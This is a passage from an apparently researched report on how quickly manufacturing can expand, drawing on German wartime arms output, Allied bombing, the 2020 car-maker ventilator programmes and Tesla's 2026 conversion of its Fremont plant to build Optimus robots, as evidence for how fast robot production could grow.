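The index of total German arms output took a little over 29 months to rise from 100 to its peak of 322, a doubling time of about 17 months, compared with about seven months for American airframe output in 1941 and 1942. German output grew unevenly. It jumped by a third between February and March 1942, barely changed between May 1943 and February 1944, then rose by about 40 per cent in five months.

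The jump in March 1942 came too early for Speer's reforms to have caused much of it. Even a simple fighter took six months to make, from raw material to finished aircraft, according to *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy.

Output was also unusually low in the base months. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, argue that Speer's officials chose them to exaggerate their later success. In September 1941 Hitler had been so sure of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), part of the official American inquiry into the bombing. The separate index for weapons fell from 126 in July 1941 to 83 in December. Weapons output almost quadrupled between the official base and July 1944, but it only tripled between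 July 1941 and July 1944. Ammunition output was higher in July 1940 than in any of Speer's first six months in office.

The index also includes arms from occupied countries. Wagenführ told British interrogators that his statistics covered production for Germany, not production in Germany, according to a report by the intelligence body BIOS. Including these countries probably affects the index's growth only slightly, because Tooze puts their share of arms production at 9.3 per cent in 1943. Officials also counted repaired aircraft, which took far less work than new ones.

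*Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016) gives the output of the whole German metalworking industry, which doubled between 1939 and 1944 as employment rose by 35 per cent and output per worker by about half. German industry became more productive, but by much less than the arms index suggests. As in the United States, arms output grew faster than industrial output as a whole because arms production took a growing share of industry's resources.

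### The traditional account of Speer's reforms

Speer's admirers credited him with cutting the number of weapon types, so that factories could make longer runs of each. He also limited small design changes and dropped finishing work, such as polishing, that didn't improve a weapon's performance. New committees made the best firms share their methods with the others.

In May 1942 the government also ordered a general switch to fixed-price contracts. Until then, many firms had been repaid their costs plus a percentage as profit, so a firm that cut its costs also cut its profit. (American contracts paid a fixed fee per plane, which at least did not reward waste.) Under a fixed price, a firm could keep some or all of what it saved.

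Wagenführ's estimates seemed to confirm that these reforms worked. By the summer of 1944 arms output had tripled, while the number of workers making arms inside Germany had grown by only 30 per cent, so output per worker had apparently more than doubled. He admitted that this estimate might be too high, because the output figure included production abroad while the worker count covered only Germany.

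The Bombing Survey agreed that Speer had removed some of the worst inefficiencies, but it saw the threefold rise mainly as a sign of how little German industry had done before. Many factories worked a single shift, and relatively few German women had joined the workforce. On this view, Germany had planned for short wars and still had plenty of unused capacity when the fighting went on longer than expected.

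Later historians have largely rejected the idea that Germany was holding back. Budraß and his co-authors point to heavy investment in arms production in 1940 and 1941, which would make little sense if the regime expected to need few weapons. They also argue that aircraft firms ran single shifts because the army kept taking their men, which left too few workers to run the spare machines at night.

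### What the aircraft firms' audits show

Budraß and colleagues tested the story of Speer's reforms against the records of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. State-appointed auditors had examined six of the firms in detail, usually every year, and some of the company files survived for the seventh, Henschel. Aircraft made up around 40 per cent of German arms production, so a different explanation for aircraft output would change the explanation for arms output as a whole.

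Most of these firms worked on the Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber designed by Junkers. In 1938 the air ministry decided to make it in very large numbers and divided the work between companies. Some made wings or fuselages, others made tail units, and several assembled complete aircraft. Junkers directed materials and labour to them and shared its production methods. Germany's largest aircraft programme was therefore already using long runs, few types and pooled knowledge almost four years before Speer took office.

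The effects also came early. Three of the firms needed an average of 100,000 hours of labour per Ju 88 in October 1939 and only 15,317 in August 1941. By the end of its 1942–43 accounting year, Junkers needed about 7,000. Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of what it bought from others. Value added per worker grew by 17.3 per cent a year in 1938 and 1939, 6 per cent in 1941, and less than 4 per cent a year in 1942 and 1943.

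These two measures are hard to reconcile for the later years, because hours per bomber seem to have halved again after August 1941. Falling aircraft prices held down the value-added figures, and some of the firms were changing products. The audits are therefore stronger evidence that rapid improvement began before Speer arrived than that it was nearly over by then.

Budraß and his co-authors attribute the growth after 1941 mainly to more workers, more equipment and fuller use of capacity. Much of that capacity was already in place, as the firms' buildings and machinery had grown by an average of 18 per cent a year before 1941 and 16 per cent in 1941, compared with 8 per cent a year after that. The air ministry chose the Ju 88 in May 1938, and the factories had the production process working well by about the end of 1941. Willow Run took roughly as long to go from contract to peak output.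 Speer took office just as the investment began to produce large numbers of aircraft.

Individual workers' skill can't explain most of the fall in hours. Junkers lost between a fifth and more than a third of its employees each year, and newcomers made up about 40 per cent of its staff. Its auditor attributed the fall to better production methods and assembly lines. Assembly lines also helped Siebel, a smaller firm, cut the average number of workers needed for the final assembly of one Ju 88 from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943. The study concludes that managers did most of the learning, as Mishina had found at Boeing.

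The journal version, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2010), adds outsourcing to the explanation. In one example from the audits, ATG, an aircraft firm in Leipzig, outsourced its engine mountings to the car maker Opel and its tail units to a metalware company. ATG's value added per worker then rose strongly, probably because it had fewer different tasks to do.

Fixed prices in the aircraft industry also predated Speer, as the air ministry had introduced them in 1937. It set the price of each batch in advance, based on the costs of earlier batches and how far it expected costs to fall. A firm that cut costs by more than forecast could keep the difference, as long as its profit stayed below a limit, originally 10 per cent of sales. Officials often underestimated how fast costs would fall. Junkers's profit per bomber rose while a price stayed the same and dropped when the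 ministry set a new one. The firm may have held back some improvements until after a price cut.

Repeated changes of product undid some of the gains. In 1940 Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg had the highest value added per worker of the seven firms. It had been building its own bomber, but that year the ministry told it to make Ju 88 wings instead. In 1942 it had to switch to a new type of bomber, and in 1944 to fighters. Workers had to learn new tasks, and some machines became useless. By 1942 Heinkel had fallen behind five of the other six firms. Henschel spent months preparing to make a Messerschmitt heavy fighter, but the ministry withdrew the order when the plant was almost ready.

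The study covers only the aircraft industry and does not establish whether makers of tanks or ammunition followed the same path. Speer had much more direct control over tank production, which grew faster than aircraft production, so his ministry may have made a larger difference there.

### The surge of 1944

Much of Speer's reputation comes from a few months in 1944. In late February American bombers attacked Germany's main aircraft factories on six consecutive days. The air ministry, which had guarded its independence, then agreed to share control of aircraft production with Speer. The two ministries set up an emergency body, the Jägerstab (Fighter Staff), with first claim on labour and materials. Aircraft output by weight doubled between February and July. The number of aircraft built rose from 1,323 in February to 3,538 in September, including almost 2,900 fighters.

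Karl Otto Saur, the official from Speer's ministry who drove the Jägerstab's work, later told American investigators that it had caused a "total revolution" in aircraft production. Tooze gives several reasons to doubt this. A fighter took six months to make, so the Jägerstab's measures could not have had their full effect before August. The air ministry had obtained 560,000 more workers for the industry in 1943 and had begun expanding engine production. That autumn it had drafted a plan for 5,390 aircraft a month by July 1944. Saur called the target unachievable, then adopted an almost identical programme once his own ministry was in charge.

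Much of this criticism comes from a report by air ministry officials, who had reason to resent losing control. But Speer told journalists in June 1944 that the recovery had been quick because his ministry had moved capacity from the tank industry into aircraft. Tank output kept rising that spring, so the aircraft factories must have had other help. Tooze concludes that Speer's control of scarce resources, including secret reserves of steel, helped the favoured programme more than new methods did. In an interview with the historian Laurence Rees, Tooze added that any industrial economy becomes more efficient when its leaders give it a single target and move resources ruthlessly towards it.

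Speer publicised each success, using slides, graphs and a speech by Hitler that Speer had largely written. At a meeting of Nazi regional leaders in August 1944, he turned July's figures into a record by adding the output he expected in the first week of August.

### Forced and concentration camp labour

German arms production depended heavily on forced labour. By 1944 one in three workers making arms for the German forces was a foreigner. The regime had forced civilians from occupied countries, prisoners of war and concentration camp prisoners to work in its factories.

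Firms used these groups in different proportions. At Junkers, foreign civilians made up more than a third of all employees in September 1943, while prisoners of war and camp inmates made up about 2 per cent. Heinkel's Oranienburg plant used prisoners from the nearby concentration camp to run more than one shift. These prisoners made up 11 per cent of its manual workers in September 1942 and 53 per cent in March 1944, when the plant held 6,240 of them.

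The Jägerstab made conditions worse. A 72-hour week became normal in the aircraft industry. Extra food and cigarettes went mostly to German workers, and managers relied on punishment for nearly everyone else. Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production at the air ministry, said he would have prisoners of war hanged in their own factories if they refused to work. In March 1944 the SS had 36,000 concentration camp inmates working in aircraft factories and hoped to supply 90,000.

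Messerschmitt's fighter plant at Regensburg subcontracted parts to the Flossenbürg and Mauthausen camps, which by that summer produced about 35 per cent of the output credited to the plant. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg and its subcamps, and many thousands more at Mauthausen. The Jägerstab also asked for workers from among the Jews whom the regime was deporting from Hungary to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered most of those it judged unfit for work.

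Forced labour also distorts the evidence on efficiency. Junkers's labour cost per Ju 88 fell by 60 per cent between 1940–41 and 1942–43, but some of that fall may reflect a growing share of workers whom the firm paid less. Germany relied partly on forced labour to keep its factories staffed while the army took millions of men, and no defensible plan for expanding industry could copy that.

### Raids on factories and cities

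The raids kept Germany from building many more aircraft, even while its output was rising. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) estimates that Germany lost the production of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. It built 53,000 in that period, so without the attacks it might have built about a third more. The estimate is rough because it depends on a judgment of how many aircraft the industry could have built without the bombing.

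They attributed about half of the loss to destroyed factories and half to dispersal. To protect production, the Germans had split large plants into many small, hidden workshops. Moving machinery interrupted work, experienced managers had to cover more sites, and parts had to travel further between workshops. The industry later began moving underground, which took millions of hours of labour and came too late to help much. The Survey still judged that the losses would have been at least as large without dispersal.

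Output kept rising partly because the aircraft finished in the spring of 1944 came from programmes begun six to nine months before, so the supply of parts peaked just as the heaviest raids took place. Machine tools also survived better than buildings. Crews often dug heavy machines out of the rubble and had them running again fairly soon, though fires ruined their motors and controls.

Most factories normally worked one shift, so they could also make up lost production by running the remaining machines for longer. A member of the Survey's aircraft team described in *Engineering and Science Monthly* how this worked after the February 1944 raids. German aircraft officials estimated that the damage would halve planned output for about two and a half months. But repairs, extra shifts and additional rations for people who worked long hours prevented any loss the following month. Production of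 single-engined fighters rose by 30 per cent in March and had trebled by September.

Attacking a component that many products shared did not always work better. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt. The first American raid, in August 1943, cut their output to 35 per cent of its earlier level by September. In October the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in another raid and suspended long flights without fighter escorts. Aircraft production never ran critically short of bearings, because manufacturers had large stocks, redesigned equipment to use fewer of them, and got more from plants that had not been hit. The Survey's aircraft team thought that attacks on engine plants would have done more damage than attacks on final assembly.

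Historians disagree more about the British raids on cities. The Survey studied ten German cities in detail and found that production usually fell moderately, then largely recovered within weeks, since most factories stood on the outskirts. It concluded that these raids had no substantial effect on the course of war production before the autumn of 1944. Tooze argues that British bombing stopped the growth of arms output in the second half of 1943. The index stayed flat for most of a year after May 1943, so the Survey's conclusion looks too strong, even though output did not fall far.

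Air defence also took up some of the output that the index counts as growth. In a signed statement after the war, reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), Speer said that about 30 per cent of the guns made in 1944 were anti-aircraft guns, and that 50 to 55 per cent of the electrical industry's arms capacity went to radar and signals equipment for air defence. Germany would have needed some of this equipment anyway, but guns used to defend factories weren't available at the front.

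### Coal, railways and fuel

Arms production finally collapsed after the bombers cut the transport links that nearly every factory depended on. In late September 1944 the RAF drained the Dortmund-Ems canal, one of the routes out of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. Repeated raids reduced the capacity of the huge railway yard at Hamm by 75 per cent, and in mid-October a destroyed bridge blocked the Rhine. Rail shipments of coal from the Ruhr stopped for several days. Earlier that month, only one in fifty trains carrying iron ore had been reaching the region.

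By January 1945 the Ruhr's steel production was 66 per cent lower than a year before. Since August, the rest of the country had gone short of 36.5 million tons of Ruhr coal, at least six weeks' normal consumption. Opel's plant at Rüsselsheim and BMW's in Munich closed in early 1945 for lack of coal. Krupp's steelworks in Essen had survived many raids, but in October 1944 an attack by 1,200 planes destroyed its electricity supply and ended its steel production.

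Dispersal now made the aircraft industry more vulnerable. The scattered workshops kept making airframes, engines and parts, but without working railways they could not get their output to the assembly plants. The aircraft index fell by 39 per cent between July and December 1944. The total arms index was 30 per cent below its peak by January 1945.

Tanks were an exception, as their output peaked in December 1944. But since the spring, Allied aircraft had been bombing the plants that made fuel from coal, and Germany had lost its oil supply from Romania. When the army attacked through the Ardennes that December, its 1,800 tanks each set off with a single load of petrol and depended on capturing more. Many new fighters had also been of little use, because the air force was short of fuel and had lost so many pilots. The number of fighter pilots killed or disabled between January and May 1944 equalled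 its entire complement.

The collapse had other causes besides the bombing. Germany had lost the Ukrainian ore mines in February 1944, and Tooze stresses that its money was also losing value. Workers had little to buy with their wages, so extra pay no longer gave them much reason to work harder, and firms preferred to hoard materials. Even so, Wagenführ named transport, coal, energy and iron as the bottlenecks of 1944, whereas in 1942 and 1943 industry had mainly lacked skilled workers and parts from suppliers.

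Germany could replace a lost assembly plant by using spare machines elsewhere, and it could use its stocks of bearings while it found substitutes. It had no comparable replacement for the Ruhr's coal or the railways that carried it. Losing an assembly plant might therefore slow the growth of a robot industry, but losing an input that every plant needed could stop it, unless manufacturers had large stocks or another source.

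## What did car makers' ventilator programmes of 2020 show?

In the spring of 2020, car makers in the United States and Britain agreed to build ventilators, machines that help patients breathe or breathe for them. Governments feared that, as Covid-19 spread, hospitals would need many times more ventilators than they had. The largest British programme began and ended within 15 weeks, whereas American car-engine plants in the Second World War took about 23 months to convert fully to aircraft engines. The ventilator programmes were faster because the firms assembled small machines that medical companies had already designed. Even so, most of the British machines arrived after the first wave had peaked and went into storage.

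### The three main programmes

General Motors began working with Ventec Life Systems, a Seattle company, on 20 March, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act*. Ventec already sold a ventilator for critically ill patients. The first workers reported to a General Motors plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on 31 March. On 8 April, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 machines. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020) reported that 6,132 were due by 1 June and the rest by the end of August.

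The government placed the order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require firms to put certain contracts first. The government could also use the act to make suppliers sell parts to General Motors, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government* (2020). General Motors had said it would build the ventilators with or without an order.

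Ford worked with GE Healthcare, which licensed a ventilator from Airon, a small Florida firm. Airon was making three a day, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Ford, GE Healthcare to produce 50,000 ventilators by July*. Ford planned to start production in the week of 20 April at its Rawsonville components plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, near where it had built Willow Run. It aimed to finish 1,500 ventilators before May, raise the total to 12,000 a month later and reach 50,000 by 4 July, according to RTTNews' *Ford, GE Healthcare To Build 50,000 Ventilators In 100 Days*. The federal contract was worth $336 million and set a deadline of 13 July, according to PubKGroup's summary.

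Britain's Cabinet Office ran a programme called the Ventilator Challenge. Its biggest supplier was a consortium of 33 aerospace, motor and engineering businesses formed on 19 March, according to Smiths' *VentilatorChallengeUK marks the end of the consortium after delivering 13,437 ventilators* (2020). The consortium built two ventilators. The ESO2 was a simplified version of an anaesthesia ventilator made by Penlon, a specialist firm that normally produced 40 to 50 machines a month. The ParaPAC was a portable model that Smiths Medical already sold.

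The fullest account of the British effort is *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020), by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. The government ordered 5,000 of Penlon's ESO2 ventilators on 26 March and another 10,000 three days later. Penlon dispatched the first on 13 April. All 15,000 were originally due by the first week of June, but in May the government cut the order to between 7,350 and 12,696. Penlon had supplied about 11,700 when production ended in early July. Smiths supplied about 1,500 of its ParaPAC ventilators.

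| Programme | Machines | Weeks from agreement to first machine | Weeks from agreement to last machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Ventec | 30,000 promised | about 4 (planned) | 23 (planned) |
| Ford, GE Healthcare and Airon | 50,000 promised | about 3 (planned) | 15 (planned) |
| British consortium | 13,437 delivered | just under 4 | 15 |

Times in the table run from the day General Motors and Ventec began work, the day the British consortium formed and, for Ford, 1 April, when the trade press reported its partnership. The American figures are commitments the companies made that spring, so they show what experienced manufacturers thought they could do. The British total is the consortium's own and is about 280 higher than the sum of the auditors' figures.

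According to a government statement in the files of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Penlon eventually made more ventilators in a day than it used to deliver in ten months. If the ten-month figure is based on Penlon's normal output of all products, that would be at least 400 a day. Penlon averaged about 140 a day over the whole run, so the claim either describes an exceptional day or counts only part of the company's usual business.

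### What the firms converted

The two American plants had made car parts rather than whole cars. General Motors chose Kokomo, an electronics factory, because it already had the clean rooms needed to make ventilators, according to WardsAuto's *Federal Contract Clears Way for Ventilator Output*. It staffed the lines with paid volunteers from the car workers' union, Fox News (2020) reported. Ford had stopped making vehicles because of the pandemic, so it could move people to ventilator work without giving up car sales. In 1940, car companies were having their best sales in years and were much less willing to convert.

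The British consortium set up seven assembly sites, including Ford's in Dagenham, McLaren's in Woking and two run by the aerospace firm GKN, according to *Ventilator Challenge UK Consortium (VCUK)*, a page by High Value Manufacturing Catapult, the research organisation that led the group. The member firms built sections of the ESO2, the electronics company STI put them together, and Penlon tested and packed the finished machines.

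This counts as conversion, but the firms reused little of the machinery that makes a car plant productive. UK Defence Journal reports that the consortium recruited and trained 3,500 assembly workers. It made about four ventilators per worker in total, which suggests that people did most of the assembly by hand. The firms could therefore start without waiting for the special machine tools that delayed conversion in the war.

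Car makers also contributed their engineers and their buying power. The trade editor Robert Schoenberger quotes General Motors as offering its purchasing and manufacturing capability alongside Ventec's medical expertise. He also reports that engineers on the Ford project took days to check whether a factory could build Airon's design in quantity, which usually takes months. Ford also sent a team to Florida to raise output at Airon's own plant while it prepared Rawsonville.

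Large orders did little to lower the price at first. The Kokomo machines cost about $16,300 each, only 3 per cent less than the $16,800 a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs a year earlier, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*. General Motors said it was making no profit and expected a loss. The ESO2 cost £9,952, including the cost of setting up production. One version of the ParaPAC cost £24,352 and another £3,558. The auditors attribute such gaps largely to what the machines could do, but also to set-up costs, which add more to the price of each machine when the run is short. The more expensive ParaPAC had a run of 988.

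As in the war, the British government took on most of the financial risk. It paid Penlon's eligible direct costs plus 15 per cent, although defence contracts with little risk to the supplier normally allow 8 to 10 per cent. It also protected the consortium against some claims over patents and faulty products, because the firms had no time for the usual checks.

### Finding the parts

The ESO2 had 582 components. The Cabinet Office agreed to pay for enough parts to build 30,000 of these ventilators, about 17.5 million parts in all, in case it needed more than it had ordered. According to the National Audit Office, securing the parts was a major challenge. Other countries were trying to build ventilators at the same time, and the supply chains for existing designs were mostly outside Britain.

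The consortium worked out early which components would be scarce or slow to arrive and ordered them in bulk. It told the auditors that the size of these orders helped it get to the front of the queue. It also checked supplies every day. It bought about 42 million parts and electronic components from more than 22 countries. This total covers both products, but it is so much larger than 17.5 million that the two counts probably use different definitions of a part.

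Buyers saved time by ordering parts before anyone knew how many ventilators hospitals would need, but this also wasted money. When the government cut the order in May, Penlon had already spent £23 million on parts for 15,000 ventilators that were never built, and it recovered about half of that money.

Buyers of finished ventilators faced shortages too. In March the British health department bought one Chinese model for about £9,000. A few weeks later it paid an intermediary about £50,000 for the same model, though the second price included transport. Ventilators from the British factories cost £18,300 each on average, including all failed designs and overheads, compared with £22,300 for those bought on the market. Domestic assembly was therefore cheaper than buying, though in a normal year it would have been the expensive option.

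### Existing designs and new ones

The Cabinet Office ordered proven ventilators and also paid firms to design new ones, partly because a new design might use components that nobody else was competing for. It expected many designs to fail and kept several going at once. After sifting thousands of offers, it supported 17 projects. The table groups them by the descriptions in the audit.

| Type of design | Projects supported | Projects that led to an order |
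|---|---|---|
| Existing product, scaled up | 2 | 2 |
| Existing product, modified or combined with another | 6 | 1 |
| New mechanical ventilator | 6 | 0 |
| New non-invasive breathing aid | 3 | 1 |

The two existing products were the ParaPAC and a pair of recently launched machines from Breas Medical, which supplied 2,000 units. The ESO2 was the only modified design to win an order. No ventilator designed from scratch for the challenge reached a patient through the programme. The successful new design, from University College London and Mercedes, was a simpler breathing aid that supplies air under pressure to people who can still breathe for themselves. The health department took it over at the end of March and ordered up to 10,000.

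The medical equipment company Draeger told the auditors that a new ventilator with several modes of ventilation takes five to seven years to go from concept to market. The British regulator, the MHRA, estimates that approval alone usually takes 18 to 24 months, but the ESO2 got emergency approval in about three weeks. In *Module 5 Report*, Hallett (2026), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, attributes this speed to close cooperation, with the regulator giving engineers feedback while they were still designing and testing.

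The requirements also kept changing. The first specification, of 14 March, was very basic because officials expected to need huge numbers of ventilators almost at once. By 10 April, doctors had learned more about the disease, and the MHRA's fourth version put more emphasis on clearing fluid from the lungs and helping patients start breathing on their own again. A team that had designed the simplest possible machine in March could find a month later that doctors wanted a better one. Combat experience had similarly led to changes in the B-24's design while Ford was trying to mass-produce it.

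A machine can also be too simple for its intended use. The health department bought 750 Chinese ambulance ventilators for £2.2 million, hoping they would be suitable for intensive care, but withdrew them after clinicians tested them and found them unsuitable. Ford's ventilator was also basic. It ran on air pressure without electricity and cost the government about $6,700, while the Ventec model had more settings and could help wean a patient off ventilation, according to Just Auto's *Ford and GE ink US government ventilator deal*.

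The best-known failure was the CoVent, which the appliance maker Dyson developed with the design firm TTP. BBC News' *Michael Gove denies trying to circumvent Dyson ventilator checks* reports that the government scrapped a provisional order for 10,000 after the machine failed to win approval, and that Dyson wrote off about £20 million. The article also says no public money was spent on the prototype, but the National Audit Office lists about £6.6 million for TTP's work on it. Hallett found that officials had judged the CoVent less useful to doctors than its rivals.

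The Cabinet Office believed that the CoVent and four other rejected machines, two of them also entirely new, could have met the standard with more time, but by May it no longer needed them. New designs were therefore too slow for this emergency, though it is unclear how many would eventually have worked. The government spent £113 million, about two-fifths of the programme's cost, on designs, parts and factory capacity for machines it never bought. MyJoyOnline's *PPE failures left NHS staff poorly protected and wasted £10bn*, a report on the inquiry's findings, gives a later figure of £143 million.

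### Too late for the first peak

In early March, planners thought England might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators in a reasonable worst case. Hospitals there had at most about 7,400 machines. The Cabinet Office first asked industry for 30,000 more within two weeks. Officials later told ministers that this target was meant only to "wake up the industry" and not to be achievable.

Covid-19 admissions peaked around 14 April, the day after Penlon dispatched its first ESO2 ventilators. By that week the Ventilator Challenge had supplied about 200 machines. The health department had bought about 400 and borrowed around 1,200 from the private sector, six times as many as the Challenge had supplied. English hospitals had 6,818 ventilator beds in operation, and 2,938 were empty. Officials knew of no patient who had needed a ventilator and gone without.

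The challenge did not overtake the health department's purchases until after the peak. By the end of June, it had supplied 12,300 machines and the department had bought 2,600. The government missed its target of 30,000 ventilators in total and did not reach that number until early August. If the worst case had happened in April, the machines would have arrived too late. Meg Hillier, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, made this point in BBC News' *Coronavirus*, but also praised officials for starting quickly. Her committee was more critical later, as the title of WiredGov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response* indicates.

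By mid-September hospitals had received about 2,150 of the ventilators the government had bought or built, or roughly a tenth. The rest were in warehouses, including a military depot at Donnington, as a reserve for later waves. The health department later helped to donate ventilators to other countries, according to its evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The programme met its numerical target mainly by continuing to build after the need had fallen, although it was reasonable to order too many in March 2020, and a stockpile has some value even if nobody uses it.

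### How far the result applies to robots

The ventilator programmes are good evidence that large manufacturers can assemble tens of thousands of small devices within months if someone else already has a working design. A robot company with a reliable product but a tiny factory might share its design with firms that have more space, staff and influence over suppliers, as Penlon and Airon did. The programmes also show that, at least under emergency rules, a safety regulator need not delay production for years if it works alongside the engineers.

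The programmes are much weaker evidence about millions of robots, partly because both ventilator designers, Penlon and Airon, used the capacity of far larger companies. Penlon's average output rose to roughly 90 times its normal rate, or six and a half doublings, in a few months. Ford planned to make over 200 times as many machines a day as Airon had. A robot industry could grow this way once, by taking over the capacity of the car industry. After that, no comparable industry would be left to take over, and further growth would require new factories and machine tools.

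The quantities were also small. General Motors and Ford together promised 80,000 ventilators over about five months, while a million robots a year would mean more than 83,000 every month. Even if a robot had no more parts than an ESO2, a million robots would need 582 million parts, 33 times as many as the consortium had struggled to secure. A capable robot is likely to have more parts than an ESO2 but fewer than a wartime bomber, which had more than 30,000 different parts.

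Hand assembly suited a short run of simple machines, but at four ventilators per worker, building a million in a similar period would take 250,000 people. Cheaper mass production would need special tooling, and none of these programmes lasted long enough to show how quickly firms could design and install it. They also did not show whether costs would keep falling with experience, since the British firms went back to their usual work after 15 weeks.

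The ventilators were also little used. Tom Clutton-Brock, who tested the British devices, said in the same government statement that the models which met the regulator's requirements could have supported patients in a pandemic. But storing a ventilator in a warehouse doesn't show how often it would break down after months on a ward. Lee thinks frequent repairs are what will hold robots back, and the 2020 programmes provide almost no evidence about that.

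## Are car factories being converted today?

At least one car maker has converted part of a factory to build humanoid robots. In 2026 Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, and used the space for a production line for its Optimus robot. Tesla announced the start of production there about five and a half months after the last cars left. It designed the line for a million robots a year, but in August 2026 it was building several hundred a week, mostly for its own use. It does not expect to supply other companies until around the end of 2027.

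### What Tesla removed and installed

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in late January 2026 that the company would stop making the Model S and Model X. The Fremont factory would keep making the far more popular Model 3 and Model Y, according to CBS News' *Tesla will end Model S and X production*. The last Model S and Model X left the line in early May.

Tesla gave up few cars to make room for the robots. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, groups the two models with the Cybertruck, Tesla's slow-selling pickup. The whole category accounted for about 50,000 of the 1.7 million vehicles Tesla built in the year to March 2026, or 3 per cent. Unlike the car companies of 1940, Tesla was converting a line it could easily spare, so its decision is weak evidence of whether a company would give up a plant whose cars were selling well.

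Tesla cleared the old line in 46 days. It broke up concrete pits with heavy machinery and removed the conveyors and robotic arms, according to 24tv.ua's *Tesla разобрала свой автозавод во Фремонте*. 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a Chinese news report from early July, says Tesla replaced the line with modular equipment, including a production line bought in Germany and dozens of smaller lines for batteries, actuators (the motorised joints that move a robot) and other components. The report gives about four months for the changeover, but the last cars had left only two months earlier, so four months was probably the plan, which Electrek had called "genuinely ambitious". Tesla was still installing the line as of its July filing.

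Tesla therefore kept the building and many of the people but little of the production equipment, much as wartime car companies did. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and Model X to the robot programme, along with dozens from the Model Y.

### How the timing compares with the war

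On 21 October 2026, nearly nine months after Musk announced the end of the two cars, Tesla said it had started production on its "high-volume lines" in Fremont (post reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production*, 2026). Chrysler took eight months from signing its tank contract to running the first tank, and it also had to put up a new building.

Chrysler's engineers had never seen a tank when they started, whereas Tesla had been designing humanoids for years and already had a pilot line at Fremont (Dnistran, *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*). Tesla had also been planning a line for a million robots a year since at least October 2025 (Tesla North, *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025), and counting from then, the work took a year.

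The date of the first output is also uncertain. Lambert says the several hundred robots a week that Tesla built in August came from the converted line, two months before Tesla's announcement. They may have been trial batches, built while Tesla was still setting up the equipment. If they count as first output, the changeover took about three months from the last car.

Musk expects the ramp-up to take much longer. In October he told investors that it would take at least a year to reach about 20,000 robots a week, the rate needed for a million a year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If Tesla reached that rate at the end of 2027, it would have taken 23 months from the decision to full output, about the wartime average for converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines. Musk has missed earlier targets for Optimus, so Tesla could well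 take longer.

Most of Tesla's planned robot capacity would come from a new factory. The company is building this second robot plant in Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year, ten times the target for Fremont. The steel frame was nearly complete in October, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X*, a Polish news report, puts the start of large-scale production there at around summer 2027. If Tesla met both targets, the converted space at Fremont would supply about a tenth of its robots. American aircraft makers also got most of their wartime growth from new plants and extensions.

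### How many robots Tesla has built

Tesla has not published a production count. Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a summary of the company's statements up to early November, confirms that the third-quarter report announced production without giving a number.

The best figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet whose report Lambert summarises. Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. If "several hundred" means 300 to 700, and Tesla kept to that rate from August through November, it built roughly 5,000 to 12,000 robots in that time.

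In January 2025, Musk said Tesla would build 10,000 robots within twelve months, according to Electrek. The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon* cites a prediction of 5,000, which it says he probably missed. By January 2026, Musk had admitted that none of the robots was doing useful work.

Tesla came much closer to its target for equipment. In October 2025 it planned to have a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, and a year later Musk said most of the line was in place. But even 500 robots a week is 2.5 per cent of the rate the line is meant to reach. Forecasts that treat a conversion as finished once the line is installed would miss nearly all of the growth in output still to come.

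Nameplate capacity, the yearly output a factory is designed to reach, can also stay well above real output for years. Tesla lists a capacity of more than 125,000 Cybertrucks a year in Texas. In the year to March 2026 it built about 50,000 vehicles in the category that includes the Cybertruck, so that line ran at no more than about 40 per cent of capacity. Weak demand may explain the gap better than trouble in the factory, but robots could face weak demand too. Tesla warns in the filing that installed capacity differs from the current production rate, and its table leaves the capacity for its Optimus robot blank.

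If Tesla did reach 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026, it would have to double output every 2.8 months to make 20,000 a week a year later. American tank production, the fastest-growing of the major wartime programmes, doubled every 3.3 months in 1941 and then slowed. A single factory can grow faster than a whole industry when most of its equipment is already in place. Penlon's ventilator output grew faster still in 2020, but Penlon had a finished design, while Tesla is still changing the robot.

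Musk expects a slow start. On Tesla's July call, he said that output would follow an S-curve, with an early stretch that was "quite flat and long" because the parts were so new (transcript published by AllMind). *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reported that at the annual meeting on 3 December he again put large-scale production at around the last quarter of 2027 and the first outside deliveries at around the end of that year. Those dates had not changed since October, but they were still about a year away and could slip.

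### Other humanoid makers

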